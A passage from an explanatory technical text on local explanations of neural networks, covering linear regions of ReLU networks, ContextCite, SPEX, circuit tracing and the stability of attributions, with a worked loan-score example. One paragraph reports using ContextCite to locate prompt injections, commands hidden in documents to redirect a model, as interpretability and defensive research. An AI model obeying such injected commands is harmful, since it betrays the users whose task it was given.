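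Chu and colleagues tested OpenBox on small networks. One had two inputs and 22 hidden units, which allow about 4.2 million patterns of active units, but its 20,000 training points fell into only 266 regions. Two others each had 784 inputs (one per pixel) and 10 hidden units, which allow 1,024 patterns. Their 8,000 training images fell into 78 regions for the network that classified ankle boots and bags, and 23 for the one that classified coats and pullovers.

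On 600 test images from each pair, OpenBox's formulas gave exactly the network's probabilities. This match was almost guaranteed, because OpenBox's formula is the network's own calculation written differently. LIME's surrogates gave different predictions, some of them below 0 or above 1.

A second test compared the coefficients for each image with those for its nearest neighbour, the most similar other image. Chu and colleagues call this form of stability consistency, and measured it by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of coefficients are proportional. OpenBox scored 1 for about half of the images, because they were in the same region as their nearest neighbours. The other half had different formulas from their neighbours, even in a network with only 10 hidden units. LIME's similarity was much lower, though random sampling probably accounts for part of the gap.

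Chu and colleagues also trained networks with non-negative, sparse weights, which made the coefficients easier to read. In these networks, one linear formula explained almost every prediction in each training set, because a single region contained 7,988 of the 8,000 images of boots and bags, and another contained 7,874 of the 8,000 images of coats and pullovers. Test accuracy on coats and pullovers was 86.7% with the constraints and 86.8% without them.

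The formula for the large coat-and-pullover region was right for 89.4% of the training images in it. Logistic regression, an ordinary linear classifier, was right for 84.7% of the whole training set, and at most 78.2% with similar constraints. Only 1.6% of the data lies outside the region, so the formula would be right for 88% of the training set even if it got all of those images wrong. A better linear classifier than the logistic regression therefore existed for the whole set. Chu and colleagues suggest that the network sets aside a few difficult images so that a linear formula can separate the rest, but this can't be the main reason for the formula's higher accuracy.

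Setting the pixels with the largest coefficients to zero changed the constrained networks' predictions more when OpenBox chose the pixels than when LIME did. This result is encouraging, but one region in these networks held nearly all the data, so the exact formula had an unusually long reach.

### How many regions there are

Different regions have different patterns of active units, so a network with N units has at most 2^N regions. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, give this upper bound along with an exact maximum for one hidden layer. With n units and d inputs, the maximum is

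C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, j) again counts the possible choices of j units. For the loan score this is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the score has as many regions as two units can make.

Deeper networks can have many more linear regions than single-layer networks with the same number of units. Montúfar and colleagues describe layers that fold their input like a strip of paper. With one input, four units can fold a line into four segments that all map onto the same interval. Any bend a later layer makes in that interval appears in all four segments. Five such layers, with 20 units in total, can produce 4^5 = 1,024 linear pieces, while 20 units in a single layer produce at most 21.

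However, this construction needs carefully chosen weights. For networks with random weights, Hanin and Rolnick proved an upper bound on the average number of regions per unit of volume. With N units and d inputs, where N is much larger than d, the bound grows as (CN)^d/d! for some constant C and doesn't depend explicitly on depth. A unit can add many borders along a line only if its sum crosses zero many times, which requires either large swings in the sum or a bias that happens to lie within the narrow range of small swings. Random weights rarely produce either, and both seem hard to learn through training.

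The proof covers trained networks only if their gradients and biases stay within limits, so Hanin and Rolnick also counted regions during training. One network had two inputs and three layers of 32 units. The formula predicts 96²/2 = 4,608 regions for it, far fewer than the 2^96 (about 8 × 10^28) possible on/off patterns of its units. They trained the network to memorise random labels for random points, a task where extra regions should help, but the count rose only by a small factor. They also found roughly 96 regions along straight lines through the input space of a digit classifier with 96 units, as their companion paper, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), had predicted.

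These counts are far below the theoretical maximum, but networks with many inputs can still have an enormous number of regions. With ten inputs instead of two, 96 units in one layer can make about 13 trillion regions. With 784 inputs, 96 units in general position make all 2^96 possible regions. The counts for image networks are small because they include only the regions that a line or plane through the input space crosses, which leaves out nearly all of them.

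More recent theory has not removed this obstacle. In *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs*, Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025), who study networks with a single input, note that no closed formula exists for the expected number of regions. According to Gaines (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, computing all the regions exactly is intractable for most networks.

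### How small the regions are

Explaining one prediction requires only the region around that instance. In *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) measure the distance from an instance to the region's nearest border. If a unit's sum is z and its gradient with respect to the input is ∇z, the distance to that unit's border is |z|/‖∇z‖. The smallest such distance over all units is the radius of the largest ball around the instance that lies inside the region. For our applicant, the two distances are 0.4/√2 = 0.28 and 0.2/√2 = 0.14, so the linear fits in the section on neighbourhoods were exact within a radius of 0.14.

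Lee and colleagues trained a four-layer network to recognise handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. The 10,000 test digits lay in 10,000 different linear regions, so an exact explanation of the network's prediction for one test digit did not apply to any of the others.

They also developed a training method, called ROLL, that enlarges the regions. In addition to the usual training objective, it penalises every hidden unit by

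‖∇z‖² + C × max(0, 1 − |z|)

The first term penalizes steep gradients, and the second penalizes sums close to zero. Both increase the distance |z|/‖∇z‖, and the constant C sets the balance between them.

| Training | Accuracy | Regions containing the test digits | Median distance to the nearest border | Median change in one pixel that reaches a border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 98% | 10,000 | 0.0006 | 0.0053 |
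| ROLL, C = 0.25 | 98% | 9,986 | 0.0092 | 0.053 |
| ROLL, C = 1 | 97% | 8,523 | 0.0297 | 0.159 |

The last column gives the smallest change to a single pixel that reaches a region's border. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, a change of two steps is enough to leave a typical digit's region in the ordinary network. With ROLL it takes about 14 steps at the same accuracy, or 41 with accuracy one percentage point lower. This is a large improvement, but the regions remain small compared with the differences between digits. Even in the last row, at least 7,046 of the 10,000 digits share their region with no other digit.

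Computing the penalty requires the gradient of every unit, which Lee and colleagues obtain by fixing the pattern of active units and running the resulting linear network on one extra input per feature, plus an input of zeros. With an approximate version, which samples three pixels at a time, each training step took a little over twice as long as in ordinary training. Measuring the distance to the nearest border took too much computation for photographs with about 270,000 input values, so the researchers instead measured how much the gradient could change within a small range around each photograph. ROLL reduced the median of this measure by only 6%.

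The distance to the nearest border can also understate a region's size, because the region may extend much further in other directions, as our applicant's triangle does. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) describes regions by their volume, eccentricity (how elongated they are) and number of borders.

### Treating groups of regions as one

Small regions would matter less if their neighbours had nearly the same formula. Crossing one border normally switches only one unit, so the formulas on the two sides should be similar unless that unit has large weights. The loan score network has only two units, and crossing x1 = x2 changes the slopes from (2, 0) to (1, 1). In a network with thousands of units, one switch would usually change much less. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2022 study that found many regions of trained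 networks redundant because their functions were similar to those nearby.

Gaines proves that a region has on average at most twice as many neighbours as the network has inputs, however wide or deep the network is. Each triangle of the loan score has two neighbours, below the limit of four for two inputs. For a network with 784 inputs the limit is 1,568, so checking all the neighbours of an average region is feasible even when listing every region is not.

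In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed groups of nearby regions as the basic elements for describing what a network has learned. Researchers usually look for meaning in single units or in directions, which are weighted combinations of units. But one unit may respond to unrelated things, such as dog noses and metal poles. The effect of a direction can also change as activity along it increases, because units in later layers switch on or off. Within one region no units switch, so every input undergoes the same linear transformation.

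Black and colleagues usually define their regions in the space of a hidden layer's activity rather than the space of inputs. They label each region with a list that has a one for each active unit and a zero for each inactive unit, and they estimate how far apart two regions are by counting the differences between their lists. They tested three predictions.

The first was that groups of nearby regions would have a single meaning. They clustered the lists from GPT-2 small, an early language model, and many clusters made sense. One contained "http" and "https", and another contained words for groups of patients in medical trials. But clustering the raw activity also gave meaningful groups, and most of the directions they found with a standard technique seemed to have a single meaning too. This test therefore doesn't show that regions are better units than directions.

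The second prediction was that borders would be denser between inputs with different meanings. To measure this density in an image classifier, Black and colleagues divided the number of units that differed between two images by the distance between the images' activity. The density was higher for pairs of images from different classes than for pairs from the same class. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it grew in later layers. They didn't find it in an untrained network.

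They also expected the predicted class to change where borders were dense as they strengthened a layer's activity. This was only partly true. Borders were densest when the activity was weakened, but many class changes occurred at high strengths where borders were sparse.

Black and colleagues say they are unsure whether the gains justify the extra complexity. Clustering puts each input into exactly one group, but an explanation may need several features at once. Many current networks also use smooth functions instead of ReLUs, which blurs the edges of their regions, and the attention layers of language models multiply activations together. Researchers can still extract linear maps from such models for a single input.

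### What an exact formula is worth in a tiny region

An exact formula is repeatable and correctly predicts the effect of any small enough change to the input. Its inequalities determine whether it applies to another input. Researchers can also use it to test surrogates, because a linear surrogate on the raw inputs, fitted only to samples from inside the region, should recover the same slopes.

But an exact formula can still mislead someone who wants to act on it. Suppose the lender replaces the loan score with a large network that imitates it closely. In the network's linear region around our applicant, the slope for x1 is −1, but raising x1 by 0.001 would take her out of that region, and beyond it the slope is 2 again. The exact explanation, that a higher x1 lowers her score, is correct only for a change too small to matter. If she raised x1 by 0.1, her score would rise by 0.197, almost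 the 0.2 that the original formula predicts.

Matching the scores closely doesn't prevent this, because a wrong slope over a distance of 0.001 hardly changes the score. A linear fit over a circle of radius 0.1 would be slightly wrong almost everywhere but would give her much better advice. The exact formula would be as useful only if the surrounding regions had similar slopes. A provider could report the distance to the nearest border and check whether neighbouring regions have similar formulas.

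The formula can also be hard to read. A digit classifier has 784 slopes for each class, and describing the region may take hundreds of inequalities. Shortening either list makes the explanation approximate again. The constrained networks of Chu and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty with sparse weights and a few large regions, but they had only 10 hidden units and two classes.

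## Local explanations of language model outputs

To explain a language model's output with a regression, we first need to represent the text as a number. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it wrote gives the probability of the whole response. An explainer can then hold the response fixed, change the prompt and record how that probability changes. The instance being explained is one prompt together with one response.

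### Removing sentences from the prompt

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) looks for the parts of a supplied text, such as a news article, that lead a model to make a particular statement. These may differ from the parts that support the statement. For example, a sentence that the model misreads can cause an error without supporting it.

ContextCite divides the supplied text into d sources, usually sentences. It keeps each source with probability ½, deletes the rest and asks the model for p(v), the probability of the original response. Here v is a list with a 1 for every source kept and a 0 for every source deleted. After repeating this many times, it uses the Lasso to fit

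log( p(v) / (1 − p(v)) ) ≈ b + w1v1 + … + wdvd

The left side is the logit of the probability, which suits a linear formula because it can take any value. In the surrogate, keeping source i multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by e^(w_i), where w_i is the source's attribution. To explain one statement in a longer response, ContextCite uses the probability of that statement given the text before it. It uses the same model calls for every statement in the response.

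In one example, 32 calls were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Sparse regression makes this possible because the number of samples it needs grows roughly as k log d, where d is the number of sources and k is the number that matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that k was usually small. In news summaries and answers to questions, few sentences changed a statement's probability by a factor of two or more when removed on their own.

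The tests of ContextCite used two models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, and up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 calls to the model, ContextCite matched or beat every alternative at finding the one, three or five sentences whose removal most reduced the probability of a statement. The alternatives included gradients, text similarity and the model's own attention weights. Attention did nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini.

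The regression is the same as LIME's but without the kernel, so its neighbourhood is very wide. For a text of 98 sentences, the average sample is missing 49, and about 95% of samples are missing between 39 and 59. The surrogate therefore describes how the model responds to texts with about half their sentences missing. The removal tests are reassuring because they delete only a few sentences from the full text, but there is no guarantee that the model responds similarly in both situations.

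A sentence's fitted weight can differ from the effect of deleting it when information is repeated. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the response has a probability of 0.9 if at least one remains and 0.1 if both are gone. The logits are 2.2 and −2.2. Without a penalty, the fit gives each sentence a weight of 2.2, which predicts that deleting one would cut the odds of the response to a ninth, but deleting only one changes nothing. If ten sentences stated the fact, each would get a weight of only 0.009, and the Lasso would probably drop them all even though the response depends on that fact.

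*AttriBoT* (2024) describes ContextCite as approximating leave-one-out scores, which measure the effect of deleting each source alone from the full text. In this example the leave-one-out scores are zero for both sentences, so ContextCite and leave-one-out measure different things. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a linear surrogate can fail when information is repeated, and suggest testing the surrogate on a few deletions that weren't used to fit it.

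Deleting sentences also causes problems that deleting image patches doesn't. If a text says "Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", removing the first sentence can make "he" refer to someone else. A model's statement may depend on the supplied text only indirectly. If a model has already written that a man was born in 1990, it can work out his age from its own output, so ContextCite may find no source for the age in the supplied text.

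Researchers tested ContextCite on prompt injections, which are commands hidden in a document to change the model's response. ContextCite ranked the injected text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, and in 90% and 85% of cases on two sets of about 20 attacks on Phi-3-mini. In one apparent failure, Phi-3-mini had refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. The model still refused when the researchers removed the injection, so the attribution was probably right.

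### Words that act together

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried single words as sources, which made the surrogate's predictions less accurate. They suggest this is partly because words depend on one another more than sentences do. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same regression to tokens, also with only one weight per source.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods with one weight per word credit "never" and "fails" with making the sentence positive, although each is negative by itself. SPEX adds terms for groups of words. Let s_i be +1 if the text keeps word i and −1 if a placeholder replaces it. The surrogate is

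g(s) = Σ_T c_T × (the product of s_i over all i in T)

where T runs over a small collection of groups. A group of one word gives an ordinary linear term, and larger groups give interactions.

We can try this on the four variants of the loan application, which scored 0.6 with both features kept, 0.6 with only x1, 0.1 with only x2 and 0 with neither. The formula

g = 0.325 + 0.275 s1 + 0.025 s2 − 0.025 s1s2

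reproduces all four scores. If x1 is kept, the two terms with s2 cancel, so removing x2 has no effect. If x1 has been removed, they add up, and removing x2 lowers the score by 0.1. LIME had to average these two cases into one coefficient of 0.033.

With 100 words there are about 79 million groups of up to five, far too many to test one by one. SPEX relies on most groups having coefficients close to zero. It queries the model on patterned sets of masks (choices of which words to keep), and a Fourier transform of the outputs from each set gives 256 totals. Each total is a sum of many coefficients, but often only one of them is large. SPEX then repeats the queries, switching certain words between kept and removed in every mask. This reverses the sign of the large coefficient if its group contains an odd number of the switched words. The pattern of reversals identifies the group, and an error-correcting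 code allows for mistakes in the pattern.

For a text of 93 to 215 words, this takes 3 sets of 256 masks in 41 versions, or 31,488 model calls. Kang and colleagues measured fidelity as R² over 10,000 new random masks per text. They used a small sentiment classifier for film reviews and Llama 3.2 3B for two collections of questions.

| Text | Length | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 64–127 words | 0.87 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
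| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP (questions on a passage) | 128–255 words | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| DROP | 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 | −5.29 |
| HotpotQA (questions on several articles) | 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

A negative R² means that the surrogate predicts worse than a constant equal to the average output. SHAP does badly because Shapley values divide up one prediction and aren't designed to predict the outputs for masked texts. LIME's kernel could have lowered its score, since the test masks remove about half of the text, but an unweighted linear fit scored within 0.01 of LIME in every row. Including interactions therefore does improve R², by 0.05 to 0.24, but on the longer DROP passages the surrogate with interactions still misses half of the variance.

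The surrogates behind these rows had between 57 and 118 terms on average. Kang and colleagues note that interpreting interactions by hand can be slow, and that SPEX can fail if the model's output doesn't depend mainly on a few interactions.

They also gave GPT-4o mini an altered version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley heads away from the people on the track. The model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed most of the error to the word "trolley", while SPEX found a harmful interaction between both uses of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". This fits the researchers' suspicion that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle, but they didn't confirm it.

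### Fewer model calls for interactions

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of calls by exploiting the fact that when a group of words has a large coefficient, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. In 20 examples each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, leaving out one member of a group with one of the largest coefficients produced a group that also had one of the largest coefficients over 80% of the time.

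ProxySPEX masks random parts of the input, records the model's outputs and fits boosted decision trees to them. Trees suit this pattern because they build a combination one test at a time. On the loan example, a tree could first test whether x1 is kept and then test x2 only where x1 has been removed. Its three endpoints, 0.6, 0.1 and 0, reproduce the scores of all four variants. ProxySPEX then converts the trees exactly into the kind of formula SPEX uses and keeps the largest terms. About 200 terms were enough to preserve the trees' fidelity.

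ProxySPEX makes αn log2 n calls to the model for n features, with α between 2 and 8. For 256 words, that is 4,096 to 16,384 calls, whereas SPEX would need 35,328. Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many calls as SPEX to reach the same R², and that its R² was roughly 15% to 25% higher than the Lasso's. The saving in time was smaller, about threefold for the sentiment classifier and fivefold for the image-captioning model, because fitting the trees also takes time. With a larger model, the calls would take up most of the time, so the saving should be greater.

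The trees did worse on an artificial function whose five-way interactions had no smaller ones inside them. The evidence for the regularity comes from surrogates that SPEX had fitted well, with an R² above 0.9, so the regularity may not hold for prompts where SPEX fails.

Even in the setting that uses the fewest model calls, ProxySPEX makes far more than ContextCite's 32. That could be worthwhile for investigating a serious error, but hardly for checking every answer. SPEX and ProxySPEX also use a wide neighbourhood, as ContextCite does, so a high R² doesn't mean the surrogate is accurate near the complete prompt.

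### Freezing the model at one prompt

With access to the model's internals, we can explain an output without removing any text. The exact formulas in the previous section relied on ReLUs, which most current language models don't use. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, obtains a linear formula by running the model on a prompt and then treating some intermediate values as constants.

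Normalisation layers divide a list of numbers by a measure of its spread, so Golden fixes the spread at its value for this prompt. Attention layers take weighted averages of information from different positions in the text, and he fixes the weights. The smooth activation functions multiply a quantity by a gate. Swish, for example, is a × σ(a), where σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and he fixes σ(a). In layers that multiply a Swish output by a second linear term, he fixes the whole Swish output.

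Every remaining step is linear. Many of these models have no constant terms in their layers, so the output is

y = J1x1 + J2x2 + … + Jkxk

Here x_i is the embedding of token i, and y is the output embedding, from which the model computes scores for the next token. J_i is a matrix that depends on the whole prompt. Golden applied this to six families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. Across the models he plotted, the typical error was about a millionth of the spread of the output values with 32-bit arithmetic, and about a thousandth with 16-bit arithmetic.

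This accuracy confirms that the calculation works, but it isn't evidence that the explanation is good. Fixing the values at the ones the model used can't change the output, and countless other sets of matrices would also turn these inputs into this output. Golden says that the formula reproduces the output only at its own prompt, so the explanation's region is a single point.

A smooth version of the loan score shows what goes wrong nearby. Replace each max(0, a) with a × σ(10a), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The applicant at (0.8, 0.6) now scores 0.569. The two gates are 0.982 and 0.881, and fixing them gives

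1.863x1 + 0.101x2 − 0.982

which is also 0.569 at the instance. But the true slopes there are 2.143 for x1 and −0.038 for x2, because changing an input also changes the gates. The frozen formula understates the effect of x1 and has the wrong sign for x2. If x1 rose by 0.1, the score would rise by 0.213, while the formula predicts 0.186.

Replacing one word in a language model's input can change the attention weights, the gates and the normalisation together. The ordinary gradient accounts for these changes, so it correctly predicts the effect of a very small change to an embedding. However, multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't reproduce the output, and real prompts differ by whole tokens, which are larger changes.

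The matrices are also large: in Llama 3.2 3B, each token's matrix has 3,072 rows and columns, or about 9.4 million entries. Golden found that a few patterns account for most of each matrix. Each pattern responds to one input direction and contributes to one output direction, and he looked for the tokens closest to these directions. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the model predicted "most". The leading output directions matched words such as "most" and "one", and the input directions matched "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with words that had no clear connection to the prompt.

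These matches are plausible, but a reader could have guessed most of them from the prompt and the prediction. The formula also treats the attention weights as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word instead of another.

### Replacement models and attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, also freezes part of the model, but it keeps the intermediate steps and tries to make them readable. It replaces the model's multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), the layers that process information at each position in the text, with a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to reproduce their outputs from a large set of *features*. Only a few features are active at a time, and they are easier to interpret than the original units. The paper uses this method to trace simple behaviours of an 18-layer language model.

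The transcoder is a surrogate for the MLP layers on all prompts, and it makes errors. The researchers turn it into a local replacement model for one prompt. They fix the attention patterns and the normalisation at their values for that prompt. The blogger rakaar notes in *Paper of the Day* that this makes the effects of features on one another linear. The researchers also add error terms, equal to the difference between the original layers' outputs and the transcoder's. With these corrections, the replacement produces the same output as the original model on this prompt.

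A replacement for the loan network could have a single feature, max(0, x1 − 0.5), that adds 1.8 times its value to the score. For the applicant at (0.8, 0.6), the feature contributes 0.54, so an error term of 0.06 is needed to reach the correct score of 0.6. For an applicant at (0.6, 0.8), the feature contributes 0.18, and adding the same error term gives 0.24 instead of the correct 0.4. Because the error term was chosen to make the first applicant's score exact, that match is no evidence that the replacement is accurate for the second.

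The result is an *attribution graph*. According to the documentation of *circuit-tracer*, a software library for building these graphs, the nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the scores of possible next tokens. An edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. Suppose a model completes "The opposite of hot is" with "cold", and the score for "cold" is 6. The graph might show a contribution of 3 from a feature for opposites, 2 from a feature for temperature and 1 from an error term. A reader can follow the edges back from the two features to the words that activated them. But no edges lead into an error term, so the graph leaves a sixth of the score unexplained.

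Because the graph describes the replacement model, the original model may work differently. Researchers test the graph by intervening on the original model, setting a feature to a chosen value and observing how the output changes. If the temperature feature contributes to "cold", suppressing it should make "cold" less likely. Such a result is better evidence than the match on the original prompt, because the error terms guarantee that match. Interventions still cover only the features someone chose to test, and forcing a feature to an unusual value can put the model in a state that no real prompt would produce, much as LIME's samples can describe impossible applicants.

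Many graphs are also hard to use. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of third-party reading notes, reports that about 25% of prompts gave satisfying insight. If that is right, the published examples probably make the method look more successful than it would be on a random prompt. According to the notes, graphs are also harder to read when a feature works by preventing an output. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, which announced the method's public release in May 2025, claims only that the graphs partially reveal the model's steps.

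Fixing the attention patterns also means that the graph shows what information moved between words but not why the model attended to those words. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) introduced a way to explain attention patterns through interactions between features and added this information to the graphs. Researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and two other organisations report on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, that they have replicated and extended the original work.

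Graphs for different prompts sometimes resemble one another. In Anthropic's study, Claude 3.5 Haiku used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. Willison, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, takes this as a hint of "an intriguing level of generalization". However, each graph has its own fixed attention patterns and error terms, so researchers would have to build another one to find out whether the model uses the same circuit for a fourth language.

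## Stability when the input changes slightly

Two loan applicants at (0.71, 0.69) and (0.69, 0.71) are almost identical. They score 0.42 and 0.40, and the lender refuses both. But the line x1 = x2 runs between them, so the exact slopes are (2, 0) for the first applicant and (1, 1) for the second. The first would learn that x2 has no effect on her score, and the second would learn that x2 matters as much as x1.

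Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed measuring such changes by dividing the distance between two explanations by the distance between the two inputs. The slopes for these applicants differ by (1, −1), a distance of 1.41, and the applicants are 0.028 apart, so the ratio is 50.

### The largest change nearby

Let e(x) be the list of attributions or slopes that explains an instance x. The *local Lipschitz estimate* is the largest ratio between x and any other input within a chosen distance ε:

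L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε

The estimate is named after the Lipschitz constant of a function, an upper limit on how fast the function's output can change as its input changes. A high estimate means low stability.

For exact slopes, the estimate depends heavily on ε. Every point within 0.14 of the applicant at (0.8, 0.6) has the same slopes as she does, so with ε = 0.1 her estimate is 0. With ε = 0.15 it is about 10, because the circle now crosses the line x1 = x2, where the slopes change by 1.41. The applicant at (0.71, 0.69) is 0.014 from that line, so the estimate there is about 100. The estimate grows without limit as applicants get closer to the line.

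Some data, such as yes-or-no answers, can't change by small amounts. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore also define a discrete version, which considers only x′ from a sample such as the test set. It is easy to compute, but it misses any instability that no pair in the sample reveals. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use a related measure called regularity, the average cosine similarity between an instance's explanation and those of its nearest neighbours in the data. For our two applicants the similarity is 0.71. Regularity doesn't account for how far away the neighbours are, so a low value can simply mean that the data are sparse.

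Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value of their estimate is ideal, and they use it only to compare methods. Such comparisons need care because methods express their attributions on different scales. For example, the gradient and SHAP both describe the linear model f(x) = 10x1 correctly but get different estimates. The gradient is the same everywhere, so its estimate is 0. SHAP's attribution for x1 is 10 times the difference between x1 and its average, so its estimate is 10.

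### The experiments of 2018

Finding the largest ratio requires a search, and each step requires a new explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next point to try. They allowed 200 evaluations per instance for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. They set ε to 0.1 and, to simplify the search, let each feature move by up to 0.1 instead of limiting the total Euclidean distance. Moving every pixel of a 784-pixel image by 0.1 gives a Euclidean distance of 2.8.

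They first explained random forests trained on standard datasets from the UCI repository, using only LIME and SHAP. In one example from the Boston housing data, two nearly identical inputs received considerably different explanations. Some of the difference may have come from the model, because a random forest's output changes in steps. For the categorical COMPAS data on reoffending, they applied the discrete version to a logistic regression on about 600 test cases and displayed the pair with the largest ratio.

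Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added gradient-based methods to the comparison when they tested a network that recognised handwritten digits. The explanations from all seven methods changed significantly under small changes to the image, and LIME's changed most. They attribute this to LIME's superpixels, since a small change to the image can alter the explanation for a whole patch. Even random noise, which barely changed the predicted probability, changed some explanations dramatically.

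The search was too slow to repeat on many larger photographs. In one example, a nearly invisible change lowered a network's probability for "bull mastiff" only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the saliency map looked very different.

They conclude that methods that query the model on altered inputs are less stable than those that use gradients. Their search for the worst case used 40 evaluations for the first group and 200 for the second, which would tend to hide such a difference because a shorter search is less likely to find the worst case. LIME's random sampling makes the difference look larger.

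### Sampling noise in the estimate

The Lipschitz estimate magnifies LIME's sampling error by dividing it by a small distance. Suppose a model is exactly linear, but sampling error makes two LIME explanations differ by 0.05. If the inputs are 0.1 apart, the ratio is 0.5. If they are 0.001 apart, it is 50, the same as for our two applicants. Searching for the largest ratio makes this worse, because the search is more likely to pick points where the sampling error is large.

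In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021), Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues explained the predictions of small neural networks with SmoothGrad and with C-LIME, a simplified LIME that fits an unweighted linear formula to normally distributed samples. For each test input, they also explained ten random neighbours and recorded the largest change in the explanation. The average of these largest changes fell towards zero as they drew more samples per explanation. Much of the instability they measured with few samples was therefore a lack of repeatability, caused by random sampling rather than by the change in input.

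The amount of noise also differs between methods. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran several methods 50 times on each instance. For random forests on two of their four datasets, SHAP gave practically the same attributions every time, while LIME did not. A comparison of Lipschitz estimates on those datasets would count LIME's extra noise as instability, so such comparisons need a baseline from unchanged inputs, like the one Burger and colleagues measured for LIME on texts.

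### Averaging the slopes

SmoothGrad's averaging reduces real changes in the slopes as well as noise. If normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to each input, the second term of the loan score, max(0, x1 − x2), is positive for 56% of the first applicant's noisy copies and 44% of the second's. The averaged slopes for the two applicants therefore differ much less than the exact slopes.

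| Width of the noise | Slopes at (0.71, 0.69) | Slopes at (0.69, 0.71) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 50 |
| 0.01 | (1.92, 0.08) | (1.08, 0.92) | 42 |
| 0.1 | (1.55, 0.44) | (1.44, 0.55) | 5.6 |
| 0.2 | (1.45, 0.39) | (1.39, 0.45) | 2.8 |

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues give a theorem that limits this ratio for any model with bounded gradients. If the steepest gradient has length M and the noise has width σ, they state that the ratio is at most M/(2σ), however many features the model has. The loan score has M = 2, so for σ = 0.1 the limit is 10, and the ratio of 5.6 is below it.

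However, the constant in the theorem is too small. The function f(x) = |x| has a slope of −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, so M = 1 and the stated limit for σ = 0.1 is 5. At x = −0.01 and x = 0.01, the averaged slopes are −0.08 and 0.08, so the change in averaged slope divided by the distance between the points is 8.

The correct limit depends on how much the noisy copies overlap. For our two applicants, the clouds of copies share 89% of their mass, and this part contributes equally to both averages. The other 11% of each cloud contributes slopes of length at most 2, which could point in opposite directions. The averages can therefore differ by at most 0.11 × (2 + 2), or about 0.45, and dividing by the distance of 0.028 gives a limit of about 16. In general, the limit is about 0.8M/σ. The published proof counts the 11% for one cloud instead of both. Correcting that step alone gives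 M/σ, which is 20 here. The main conclusion still holds, since a limit exists and doesn't depend on the number of features.

The theorem also covers C-LIME, since the two methods agree given enough samples, but it doesn't cover standard LIME for tables, which groups input values into bins. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, point out that two inputs in the same bins get the same explanation, while two very close inputs on either side of a bin's edge may get completely different ones. This can happen even with a linear model, whose slope is the same everywhere. In the earlier example of a model with slope 2 and four equal bins, the coefficient was 0.33 in the third quarter and 1 in the top quarter. For inputs of 0.749 and 0.751, the ratio of the change in coefficient to the change in input is therefore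 333.

Averaging makes the explanation less faithful to how the model responds to small changes. If the first applicant raises x1 by 0.01, her score rises by 0.02, but the averaged slopes predict a rise of 0.0155. They also give x2 a slope of 0.44, although a slightly higher x2 wouldn't raise her score.

The averaged slopes can be more accurate for larger changes. If the second applicant raises x1 by 0.1, she crosses the line x1 = x2 and her score rises by 0.18. Her exact slopes predict a rise of 0.1, while the averaged ones predict 0.144. But if the first applicant raises x1 by the same amount, she stays on her side of the line, and her exact slopes correctly predict a rise of 0.2. A user therefore can't choose the width of the noise by stability alone.

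### Stability that comes from the model

Khan and colleagues study how the smoothness of a model affects its explanations. They call a model *probabilistically Lipschitz* with constant L if its outputs differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs for at least a fraction 1 − α of the pairs of data points within a distance r of each other. They define the *astuteness* of an explanation method as the fraction of these pairs whose explanations differ by at most λ times the distance between the points.

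For SHAP, they prove that a smooth model guarantees astuteness with

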